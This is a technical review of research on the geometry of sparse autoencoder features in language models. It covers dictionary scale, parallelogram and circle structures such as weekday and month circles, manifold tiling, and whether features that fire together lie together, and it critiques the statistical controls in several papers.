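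The limit on active features per text also rose with dictionary size, from 32 in the small dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When the limit was 128 at every size, the dip disappeared, which suggests that too few active features caused the splitting. The paper explains the San Francisco cluster in Claude 3 Sonnet the same way. It proposes that the features lie close together because they all include a common regional direction, and that a weaker sparsity penalty would separate them, but it did not test this on Claude.

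The prediction that larger dictionaries will solve the problem also seems to conflict with the results of Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in dictionaries of about 65,000 features than in those of about 16,000. But the two sets of experiments used different kinds of model, and Chanin and colleagues found less absorption when more features could be active. Running the atomic-feature tests on the residual stream of an ordinary language model would show whether the disagreement is real.

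Even if broad and narrow features both return, their positions on the map may not be meaningful. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* points out that when $C$ always occurs with $P$, a dictionary can reconstruct the same activations with different directions. For example,

$$P + C = 2P + (C - P)$$

The features in a dictionary with the directions $P$ and $C - P$ activate on exactly the same text as those in one with $P$ and $C$. But after rescaling to length 1, $C - P$ has a cosine of −0.71 with $P$, while $C$ has a cosine of 0. A penalty on summed activation would discourage the dictionary with $C - P$, but a limit on only the number of active features would not. With only that limit, a narrow feature could end up close to its parent, at right angles to it or pointing partly away from it.

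### Choosing the scale of a map

The right dictionary size depends on what the map is for. Showing a rare concept takes roughly as many firing features as there are tokens between mentions of it. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens would need about 10 million firing features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, this took a dictionary of 34 million features, because most of them did not fire. A few thousand features may be enough for an overview of common topics, and they will be easier to read.

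Larger dictionaries are not reliably better for other tasks either. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested how well the best single feature from each GPT-2 dictionary could classify text in eight datasets, such as reviews by sentiment. The effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. Larger dictionaries generally did worse at removing one concept without disturbing others. The paper recommends trying several sizes. Bricken and colleagues suggest using a coarse dictionary to find broad categories and then a finer one to study a category in detail. They found the base64 feature for encoded text this way.

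A map should also include the number of features active per token. Two dictionaries of the same size can split a topic differently if one has 20 active features per token and the other has 320, and the sparser one will probably have more composite features. Without this number, readers comparing two maps cannot tell whether a tighter cluster on one comes from the model or from the sparsity penalty.

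The number of dots in a region, such as the large code region on Google's 2025 map, depends partly on how finely the autoencoder divided the topic. Counting the code features in dictionaries of several sizes would show whether the code region's share of the map is stable.

Nested dictionaries make it practical to draw one map at several scales. The first 2,048 features can serve as the overview, and later groups can add detail without replacing the broad features. Nested dictionaries can also help check ordinary maps. If a cluster on an ordinary map is much looser in a nested dictionary trained on the same layer, the sparsity objective probably created part of the cluster.

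## Parallelograms and circles among related features

Related features may form shapes as well as lie close together. Researchers have looked mainly for parallelograms and circles in small groups of features. The features for "Austria", "Vienna", "Switzerland" and "Bern" would form a parallelogram if the step from each country to its capital were the same, and this would show how the model relates countries to capitals. A circle would reflect a cycle, such as the days of the week.

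### The search for parallelograms

The idea comes from older word embeddings, which give each word a single vector. In these, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen":

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{woman}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{man}} \approx \mathbf{v}_{\text{queen}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{king}}$$

Four points with this property are the corners of a parallelogram. If the two steps have the same direction but different lengths, the points form a trapezoid. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) called both shapes "crystals" and searched for them in Gemma 2 2B. They subtracted every vector from every other and grouped the differences with k-means. Each group should contain one relation, such as country to capital.

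This search found "mostly noise" among decoder directions. The clear examples of crystals come from the model's own activations, although the paper's abstract says that the dictionaries contain crystals.

The method may have produced some of the noise. If three decoder directions $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are at right angles to each other, the differences $\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{a}$ have a cosine of 0.5 just because both start from $\mathbf{a}$. When two pairs share a relation but no feature, the cosine between their differences is roughly the fraction of each difference's squared length that comes from the relation. Unless that fraction is above one half, k-means is more likely to group differences by a shared feature than by a shared relation.

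A dictionary can also represent a relation without any parallelogram among its features. Suppose the activation for "Bern" is a Switzerland direction plus a capital-city direction, and the activation for "Vienna" is an Austria direction plus the same capital-city direction. The activations for the two countries and their capitals then form a parallelogram, but three features (Austria, Switzerland and capital city) are enough to describe them. The failed search is therefore weak evidence against parallelograms in the model's activations, though a good reason not to expect them on a map of decoder directions.

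### Word length and linear discriminant analysis

To find out what had gone wrong, Li and colleagues examined the activations of an early layer, where many features correspond to a single token, using word pairs from an existing collection of relations. Even here, the candidate groups of four were usually far from parallelograms. In layer 0, the differences between paired words varied mainly along a direction that mostly tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. They call directions like this, which are unrelated to meaning, distractors.

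In a toy example, the step from country to capital has length 1 on one axis, and each letter of word length adds 0.3 on another. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", so the difference between them is (1, −0.3). "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland", so their difference is (1, −2.1). Both pairs have the same relation, but word length lowers the cosine between their differences from 1 to 0.67.

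Li and colleagues removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis, or LDA. The method takes points with group labels, here differences labelled by relation, and looks for directions $\mathbf{w}$ that maximise

$$\frac{\mathbf{w}^\top S_B\,\mathbf{w}}{\mathbf{w}^\top S_W\,\mathbf{w}}$$

where $S_B$ measures how far apart the group averages are and $S_W$ measures the spread within the groups. Word length varies a lot among country–capital pairs, so it makes the denominator large and LDA discards it. After the projection, the groups were much tighter and the examples came much closer to parallelograms and trapezoids.

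LDA uses the labels to choose its projection, so with enough dimensions it can separate any groups, including randomly labeled ones. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, some linear projection will collapse up to 2,305 typical points into whatever groups the labels specify. More data reduces the problem only slowly. If two groups of points are drawn from the same noise distribution, the between-group share of variance along the best direction averages $d/(N-1)$ for $N$ points in $d$ dimensions. With 5,000 word pairs, that is still 46%.

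Software can limit overfitting by first reducing or smoothing the data, but the proper check is to fit LDA on some pairs and see where it places the others, or to repeat the analysis with shuffled labels. Li and colleagues report neither test, so their sharper groups may partly result from overfitting. The finding about word length doesn't have this weakness, because the axis came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions of variation without labels. Li and colleagues also found that LDA separated the relations more easily in layer 12 than in early layers. Overfitting should affect every layer about equally, so this difference suggests some of the structure is real.

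### The same shapes from nonsense

There has been a similar debate in related work. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score each token as a candidate for the next word. They first "whitened" the vectors, rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction, and then estimated a vector for each category from its words, using a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

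Their theory predicts that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a vector perpendicular to it. It also predicts that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional equivalent). Their measurements on Google's Gemma 2B, whose vectors have 2,048 entries, appeared to confirm both predictions.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an informal write-up, ran the same code on five categories of about 100 random words each. One category began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The nonsense categories also produced right angles and simplices. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same shapes with random, untrained unembedding vectors.

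Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Whitening tends to push word vectors towards right angles. Suppose that it succeeds completely, that every word vector has length 1, and that a category's vector is the average of its words. For a parent category $P$ with $n$ words and any child category $C$ made from some of those words,

$$P\cdot P = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad P\cdot C = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P\cdot(C-P)=0 .$$

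The right angle follows from the child's words being a subset of the parent's, regardless of what the words mean. Simplices arise even more easily, since any three points not on a line form a triangle.

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a revised version of the paper that includes them and covers 593 noun categories from the WordNet hierarchy. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, the right angles remained, as expected from the arithmetic. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. For unrelated words with vectors at right angles and a child half the size of its parent, this changes the expected cosine between $P$ and $C-P$ from 0 to about −0.24. The cosine for the shuffled vectors fell to around −0.2, but the cosine for the real ones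 stayed near 0.

This is good evidence that words in a category share a direction that extends to words outside the sample. In another test that supports this, they fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it, on a scale where 1 means full membership. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the vectors, the held-out words scored about 0, while the words used for fitting still averaged exactly 1 by construction. That gap is a sign of overfitting, and Li and colleagues could check for it by running the same test on their word pairs.

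The evidence for the simplices is weaker after this exchange. Park concedes in the reply that the tokens are somewhat dispersed instead of concentrated at the corners. A reader who repeated the nonsense test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, but they were smaller than those for animals. The useful measurements are therefore the size of the simplex and how close held-out words come to its corners.

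The write-up also objected that joy and sadness looked orthogonal, although they are opposites. Park answered that the plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, their cosine was 0.22, so they are mildly similar.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) repeats the parent–child test on embeddings built from how often words occur together, and traces the geometry to those statistics. If so, the right angles are real but reflect patterns in text more than anything specific to language models. None of this work tested sparse autoencoder features, but it matters for them because any search for shapes in thousands of dimensions needs the same controls.

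### Weekdays and months on circles

The evidence for circles is much stronger. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* grouped features with similar decoder directions into clusters, then looked for circles in the activations that each cluster reconstructs. For each cluster, the team ran text through the autoencoder, reconstructed the activations using only that cluster's features, and ignored tokens on which none of them fired. They then plotted the reconstructions on their principal components.

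In layer 7 of GPT-2, the reconstructed activations for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lay around a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circle usually appeared on the second and third components, because the first reflected how strongly the cluster fired. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone, with the circle growing as the activation gets stronger.

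Neither the autoencoder nor the clustering used the calendar, and the order of the points is hard to explain by chance. Seven weekdays can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders and twelve months in about 20 million, ignoring starting point and direction. The team chose the components that showed the circle most clearly, which makes a chance ordering of the weekdays somewhat less surprising but does not explain the order of the months.

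A circle could still be a combination of two one-dimensional features. A two-dimensional feature might split into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. The paper calls the feature irreducible if no rotation of its axes splits it in either way. It scores each condition. Of 1,000 GPT-2 clusters ranked by the product of the two scores, the weekday cluster came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When the scores were combined differently, the months dropped to 105th.

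These are high ranks, but the team had already picked out the three clusters by eye and did not find many more that it could interpret. The paper lists possible reasons: the other high-scoring clusters may be hard to recognise, they may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may miss interpretable ones, or there may be few to find.

### Whether models use the circles

To test whether models use these circles, the team asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and "What month is four months from January?"

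| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, which would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. A circle in the activations therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can calculate with it.

In Mistral and Llama, the team changed the activation on the day or month in the question. They fitted a linear map from the activation's first five principal components to a circle, with each day or month at its calendar position. Then they moved the activation to another day or month's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day or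 month. When they tried points across the plane, the model's top answer depended on the point's angle.

The fitted map is a weak point for weekdays, because a linear map from five dimensions could place seven days on a circle in nearly any order. A further experiment on Mistral avoids most of this problem by using the plane that the clustered decoder directions had already defined in layer 8. The team measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means that the change worked. In layer 8, the decoder plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the map fitted to that layer's activations. When the team applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the decoder plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted map gave 0.03. The model therefore uses the circle found through the dictionary, at least for this task.

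Mistral also places times between the days. The activation for "very early on Monday" is shifted towards Sunday on the circle, and the one for "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

### How features cover a circle

A dictionary can describe a circle only with straight directions. If $m$ features are spread evenly around the circle, neighbouring directions are $360/m$ degrees apart and have a cosine of $\cos(2\pi/m)$. Reconstructing a point between two neighbouring features requires both to fire. For a perfectly reconstructed circle of radius 1, the sum of their activations averages $\tan(\pi/m)/(\pi/m)$.

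| Features on the circle | Cosine between neighbours | Average summed activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 1.01 |

Researchers call this tiling. Finer tiling lowers the sparsity penalty, although the reductions quickly become smaller. It also changes how the circle appears in the decoder directions alone. With 24 features, each has two near-duplicates, but with four, each is at right angles to its neighbours and points directly away from the feature opposite, so nothing in the directions suggests that they belong together. A cosine threshold of 0.5 would link neighbours only if there were at least seven features. Real clusters are somewhat easier to detect, because features on a cone also share a component that raises all the cosines.

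### When tiling crowds out new concepts

Tiling has a cost if it uses up features that could have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues treat the training of an autoencoder as a problem of dividing $N$ features among concepts. Concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ features, and training minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

A single feature minimizes the loss $L_i$ for a concept that is either present or absent. More features may keep lowering the loss for a feature manifold, which is a curve or surface that represents a continuous or cyclic quantity. If so, an extra feature on a very common manifold can reduce the total loss more than the first feature for a rare concept.

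Whether a larger dictionary uses its extra features mainly to tile manifolds or to find new concepts depends on two rates. Suppose the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of features tiling it, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, further tiling soon does little to reduce the loss, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, that number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large would find only five times as many concepts. In one simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

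Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. They measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. For $\alpha$, they suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how steeply firing frequencies fall off in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. But the measured slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, and by their formula the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$. That would make $\alpha$ negative, which suggests the harmless case. They also warn that absorption and tiling could distort these frequencies.

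Their best argument against the harmful case uses data whose points lie at varying distances from the centre, as on the cones that GPT-2's weekdays form. On such data, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra features after about two per dimension, or four for a circle, and did not tile the circle. This is probably because of the encoder. A feature fires when the activation's component along its encoder vector exceeds a threshold, and that component grows with distance from the centre. A threshold that confines a feature to within 15 degrees of its direction at a distance of 0.5 lets it fire up to 76 degrees away at a distance of 2.

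Michaud and colleagues also looked for near-duplicates in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Features were much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but in some dictionaries only 10 to 100 had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, about what adjacent features would have if 24 were evenly spaced on a circle. In the dictionary they examined further, which has about 262,000 features, each active feature with a neighbour this close was paired with one that never fired in over 250 million tokens. Many of the active features responded to single digits or letters. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that training began to tile a manifold with these features and then silenced one of each pair.

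This makes finely tiled circles unlikely in that dictionary, but many features could still tile surfaces with more dimensions. Among ten thousand random directions in eight dimensions, each typically has a cosine of only about 0.94 with its nearest neighbour, so a search for values above 0.97 would miss most of them.

### Recovering a manifold from its features

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold.

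| Outcome | Which features fire |
|---|---|
| Compact capture | The same small group everywhere on the manifold |
| Shattering | Different features on different parts |
| Dilution | Many features whose parts overlap, with no small group that suffices |

Autoencoders were first trained on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres, Möbius strips and other shapes. They captured the shapes best when about four features could fire at once. The shapes shattered when fewer could fire and became diluted when more could.

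They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on quantities such as temperature, age, colour and the day of the week. For each quantity, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so these dictionaries were in the diluted state.

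Individual features responded to parts of a manifold, and those parts were not always continuous. For calendar years, most dictionaries had features that fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others that carried information about the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, describes a feature labelled as cold weather at one end and one labelled as extreme heat at the other. Someone reading the two labels separately would have little reason to see them as parts of one scale.

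The practical problem is how to find the features that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity: decoder cosine, the correlation of activation strengths, pointwise mutual information (how much more often two features fire together than chance predicts), the probability that one fires given that the other does, and couplings from an Ising model. This model, borrowed from physics, describes which features are on or off together:

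$$\log p(\mathbf{s}) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

Here $s_i$ is +1 if feature $i$ fires and −1 if not. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ describes the direct link between features $i$ and $j$ after controlling for all the others. The coupling is positive for features that fire together and negative for features that tile separate parts of a manifold, because those features exclude each other. A strong coupling of either sign is a reason to group two features.

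The Ising couplings and the conditional probability separated the manifolds most clearly, whereas decoder cosine and the correlation of strengths failed. This suggests that features for one quantity can be scattered across a map of decoder directions. But the comparison used only three features each for colours, days and temperature. If Bhalla and colleagues chose those features by the same step-by-step procedure as before, they would have favoured features that add something new. Such features tend to point in different directions, which would put cosine at a disadvantage. This may be why cosine failed on weekdays here, although it had recovered them in GPT-2 and Mistral.

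Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to a whole dictionary without labels and recovered groups for temperature, colours and political leaning. They also found a manifold they had not been looking for, which represents the degree of error and imprecision in scientific measurements. They still describe such grouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make the couplings less clear.

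They also compared the autoencoders with one another. The decoder directions matched only weakly, but the activation patterns on the points of a given manifold agreed closely. They conclude that dictionaries preserve the geometry even when individual features differ. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, since any autoencoder that reconstructs a curve well must keep its points in order. A stronger test would be to run the Ising method separately on each dictionary, without labels, and check whether it finds the same manifolds.

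## Whether features that fire together lie together

Circles and parallelograms involve only a few features each. A broader claim is that, across the whole dictionary, features that fire in the same kinds of text also lie in the same part of the space. Li and colleagues call such regions "lobes", by analogy with the brain, where neurons with similar functions often sit close together. They grouped features by firing patterns alone, then checked where the decoder directions in each group lay. This makes their test stronger than finding a patch of code features on a map and naming it afterwards.

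### From firing counts to lobes

Li and colleagues used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. On average, 41 of these features are active per token. They ran the model on up to 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents in The Pile, a large public collection of text and code, and divided the tokens into blocks of 256. A feature counted as firing if its activation exceeded 1. Two features co-occurred if both fired anywhere in the same block, which is a looser relationship than firing on the same token.

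Raw co-occurrence counts would mostly reflect how common each feature is, so they have to be converted into a measure of association. Suppose that among 1,000 blocks, feature A fires in 100, feature B in 80, and both in 60.

| | B fires | B does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A does not fire | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

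$$\phi = \frac{ps-qr}{\sqrt{(p+q)(r+s)(p+r)(q+s)}} = \frac{60\times 880-40\times 20}{\sqrt{100\times 900\times 80\times 920}} \approx 0.64$$

Here $p$ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, $q$ the number in which only A does, $r$ the number in which only B does, and $s$ the number in which neither does. The sums under the root are the table's row and column totals. Phi is 1 if the features always fire in the same blocks and 0 if they fire together exactly as often as they would by chance.

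Li and colleagues tried four other measures. Jaccard similarity divides the number of blocks where both features fire by the number where at least one does. The Dice coefficient divides twice the number of shared blocks by the sum of the two features' counts, and the overlap coefficient divides the number of shared blocks by the rarer feature's count. Simple matching is the share of blocks in which both features fire or neither does. The next table compares the pair above with two unrelated pairs. In one, each feature fires in 900 blocks, and the two fire together in 810, as chance predicts. In the other, each feature fires in 10 blocks, and the two never fire together.

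| Measure | Related pair | Two common, unrelated features | Two rare, unrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.64 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Dice | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Overlap | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Simple matching | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Only phi ranks the related pair above the other two pairs. The other measures partly group features by how often they fire, which may be why phi matched the geometry best.

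Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering to the table of phi values to divide the features into a chosen number of lobes. They repeated the clustering with the cosine similarities of the decoder directions in place of phi, which gave a second grouping based only on geometry.

### Code, conversation and science

With two lobes, the dictionary split into roughly equal halves, one active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English half mainly split into one lobe for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. The lobes looked compact on a t-SNE plot, but t-SNE distorts distances much as UMAP does.

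To label the three lobes, Li and colleagues ran another 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features firing in each block. This tended to be the code and mathematics lobe for documents on those subjects, and the dialogue lobe for chat comments and parliamentary proceedings. These results help describe the lobes but aren't independent evidence that they exist, because any grouping of features by the passages they fire on together will tend to separate types of passage.

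Spectral clustering assigns every feature to a lobe, even one that fires equally in code and English, so the lobes don't show that half of the model's features are about code. The Pile also contains a lot of code and scientific text, and the same dictionary might be divided differently using a collection of novels and news.

### What 954 standard deviations measures

Li and colleagues compared co-firing with geometry in two ways. They measured the adjusted mutual information between the grouping of features by co-firing and the grouping by geometry. This score is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only as much as expected by chance. They also trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. They scored it on the other 20% with balanced accuracy, which gives every lobe equal weight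 regardless of size.

The null model for the mutual information test shuffled the labels of the geometric clusters, and the one for the classifier test replaced the decoder directions with random unit vectors. The real mutual information was 954 standard deviations above its null model, and the real classifier result was 74 above its own, so chance is an implausible explanation for either.

Those figures are a poor measure of how strong the relationship is, because with so many features even a weak one is easy to detect. Suppose both methods divide 16,384 features into two equal groups, and the groupings agree on 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance. The adjusted mutual information would be only about 0.06. But across random shuffles of the labels, the score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.00006, so the result would still be roughly 950 standard deviations from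 chance. The mutual information and the classifier's accuracy are better measures of how distinct the lobes are, and both were highest for phi.

A classifier can identify a lobe's features accurately even if the lobe isn't a tight cluster. Suppose that every code feature in a 2,304-dimensional space has a component of 0.05 along some direction, every English feature has −0.05 along it, and the features are otherwise random. A classifier using that direction would be correct about 99% of the time, but the average cosine between two code features would be only 0.0025, far below the typical size of 0.021 for random pairs. The lobe would be one side of a very diffuse cloud, and a list of nearest neighbours would barely reveal it.

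### How far the result depends on the choices

All five co-occurrence measures produced a code and mathematics lobe, but the lobes match the geometry better with some measures than with others. Li and colleagues limit their claim to groupings that are coarse enough.

Evidence at a finer scale is less encouraging. The researchers who found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 also tried grouping features by Jaccard similarity. One of them said, in a comment on a post by Jake Mendel, that this did not produce interesting clusters, whereas grouping by decoder cosine similarity did. Jaccard may be the wrong measure because it is biased towards common features, or the link between co-firing and direction may hold for broad types of text but not for small families of concepts.

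Li and colleagues calculated phi between each feature and its nearest neighbours by cosine, and between each feature and randomly chosen features. Near neighbours had higher values than random pairs in layer 12, but the difference was smaller in layer 0. Many features in early layers respond to a single token, and words with similar roles don't necessarily appear in the same passage. For example, an author who writes "colour" rarely also writes "color", even though it makes sense for a model to represent the two similarly.

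### Similar directions can cause similar firing

A feature fires when the activation points far enough along its encoder vector. If two features have similar decoder directions and each encoder resembles its decoder, the same activations will tend to make both features fire. Some co-firing would then result from how autoencoders work, whatever the features mean.

In Gemma Scope dictionaries, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are fairly similar. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine of around 0.8 between them in Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of the model in which the lobes were found. The average is lower in early layers, which could also contribute to the weaker link in layer 0. In Llama Scope, a collection of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, the average is substantially lower in all layers. Measuring lobes there would help test whether the link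 depends on the similarity between encoder and decoder, because if it does, it should be weaker in Llama Scope.

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, features with similar encoders may fire together because of shared sparsity constraints, without sharing meaning. The paper therefore recommends using cosine similarity between decoders to find redundant features. But if features with similar decoders usually have similar encoders too, comparing decoders doesn't rule out this explanation for lobes.

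The problem can affect whole lobes as well as close neighbours. Suppose code shifts the model's activations in one direction. Features whose encoders point partly in that direction will fire more on code, and their decoders will tend to point that way too. Even a dictionary of random directions, with matching encoders, would have a code lobe. The random-direction test cannot rule this out, because Li and colleagues replaced the directions but kept the lobes they had found with the trained dictionary. A better control would fix random directions first, run the model's activations through them, and compute new lobes from their firing patterns. If those lobes were just as easy to predict, the result would show that code and English activations differ, but it would not show anything specific about the learned features.

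### Whether co-firing groups do anything

Calling a region functional suggests that it affects the model's behaviour, which counting co-occurrences cannot establish. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested much smaller groups of co-firing features in Gemma 2 2B by intervening on them. It linked features in adjacent layers if their activations across a prompt had a correlation above 0.9, discarded features that fire on more than 1% of tokens, and treated each connected set as a component. The method doesn't use decoder directions.

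Many of these components correspond to a country, a word or a relation such as "capital city". When Deng and colleagues switched off the component for China and amplified the one for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". Swaps between countries succeeded 96% of the time on average, swaps between words to be translated 75%, and swaps between verbs 48%. The features' written descriptions were a poor guide to what the components represented. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland.

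This is good evidence that co-firing can identify groups of features that affect the model's output. But a component that follows "China" through the layers is very different from a lobe of several thousand features in one layer. A comparable test for lobes would be to remove the code lobe's contribution and check whether this harms predictions on code more than removing an equally active random set of features does.

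### Modules without regions in models of cells

Groups of features that fire together don't always form regions on the map. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes autoencoders trained on two models that take lists of active genes in single cells as input, rather than text. For one of them, Geneformer, each of 18 layers has a dictionary of 4,608 features in 1,152 dimensions, with 32 active at each position.

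Kendiukhov linked features that were active at the same position more often than chance predicts, then searched the resulting network for modules, or groups of densely connected features. Each layer had 6 to 12 modules, 141 in total, and they covered at least 96% of the features that ever fired. In the first layer, the modules corresponded to recognisable processes such as cell division, immune signalling and metabolism. Yet no UMAP plot of the decoder directions showed a clear structure, and cosine similarities between decoder directions were only 0.075 standard deviations higher within modules than between them.

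Kendiukhov concludes that the directions spread almost evenly over the sphere, citing an average cosine of 0.0007 between them. An average near zero is weak evidence for this, because positive and negative values cancel. The average absolute cosine was 0.033 to 0.040, depending on the layer, compared with about 0.024 for random directions in 1,152 dimensions. The directions are less evenly spread than random ones, though the excess in cosine size mostly doesn't correspond to the modules.

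The contrast with Gemma may also be smaller than it looks, because the two studies tested different things. In an idealised case with two equal groups in 1,152 dimensions, a classifier that knows the right direction can identify a feature's group 87% of the time when the gap between the groups is 0.075 standard deviations. Running Li and colleagues' classifier on Geneformer's modules would show whether the modules are absent from the geometry or just too diffuse to appear in UMAP.

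The studies also defined co-firing differently. Kendiukhov required two features to be active at the same position, whereas the Gemma analysis used 256-token blocks, in which features can fire on different words. When an autoencoder can activate only a limited number of features at once, using two with nearly identical directions adds little, since one could represent most of what the pair does. Training may therefore push apart features that fire at the same position, even when features from the same kind of passage lie together. Repeating the Gemma analysis with single-token blocks would test this explanation.

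### What superposition leaves unexplained

Superposition explains why features overlap, but not which ones should. In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel (2024) considers a hypothetical account of an activation space that includes every feature and when it fires, but in which the feature directions are random and nearly orthogonal. If that account were sufficient, a UMAP of the real directions should show no structure. Instead, it groups related features, and the weekdays lie in order on a circle. Mendel concludes that the positions of features contain information that their descriptions leave out.

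Several readers objected to a remark in the post that someone might also specify the correlations between features. One replied that this gives "the entire game away", because a full table of correlations fixes the arrangement of features up to a rotation. This is true by definition if the correlations are cosines between directions. If they are correlations between firing patterns, the claim is substantial and needs evidence, and it is close to what later theorists try to establish.

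Mendel also suggests that ordered shapes like the weekday circle are probably common. The search that found the circle gives this limited support, because only the days and months seemed clearly interesting among the roughly 2,000 clusters examined in Mistral 7B. Loose grouping by topic appears to be much more common than precise shapes.

### Correlations in the training text

One explanation for the grouping is that overlap between related features can be useful. Suppose a network must store two equally common words in one dimension. If the words are uncorrelated, the best it can do is store one and lose all the variance of the other. If their occurrences have a correlation of 0.6, giving both words the same direction loses a total of only 40% of one word's variance, because the presence of either is evidence for the other.

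Prieto and colleagues studied this effect on real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia and trained a small autoencoder to compress those lists. With 200 dimensions, a UMAP of the word directions had distinct clusters for categories such as sports and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, where the network had more room to keep words apart. The clusters returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is standard in training language models.

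The word "Beatles" shows how the overlap helps. The network could hardly reconstruct it when it was the only word in the list, but in 81% of the test passages containing it, the other words improved the reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the network's ReLU and a negative offset suppressed the false signal they produced.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a more exact account for word embeddings in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. If two words appear together $r$ times as often as chance predicts, the corresponding entry in their table of co-occurrences is

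$$M = \frac{2(r-1)}{r+1} .$$

The table's entry for a pair of words is 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they appear together three times as often as chance, and −2 if they never appear together. Embedding methods such as word2vec learn the largest patterns in this table. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two word vectors approximately equals their entry, so words that appear together have vectors that point in similar directions.

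The theory also predicts the circle of months. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and any table with that symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its main patterns. Plotting the months on the two longest waves gives a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings and in the internal activations of a large language model.

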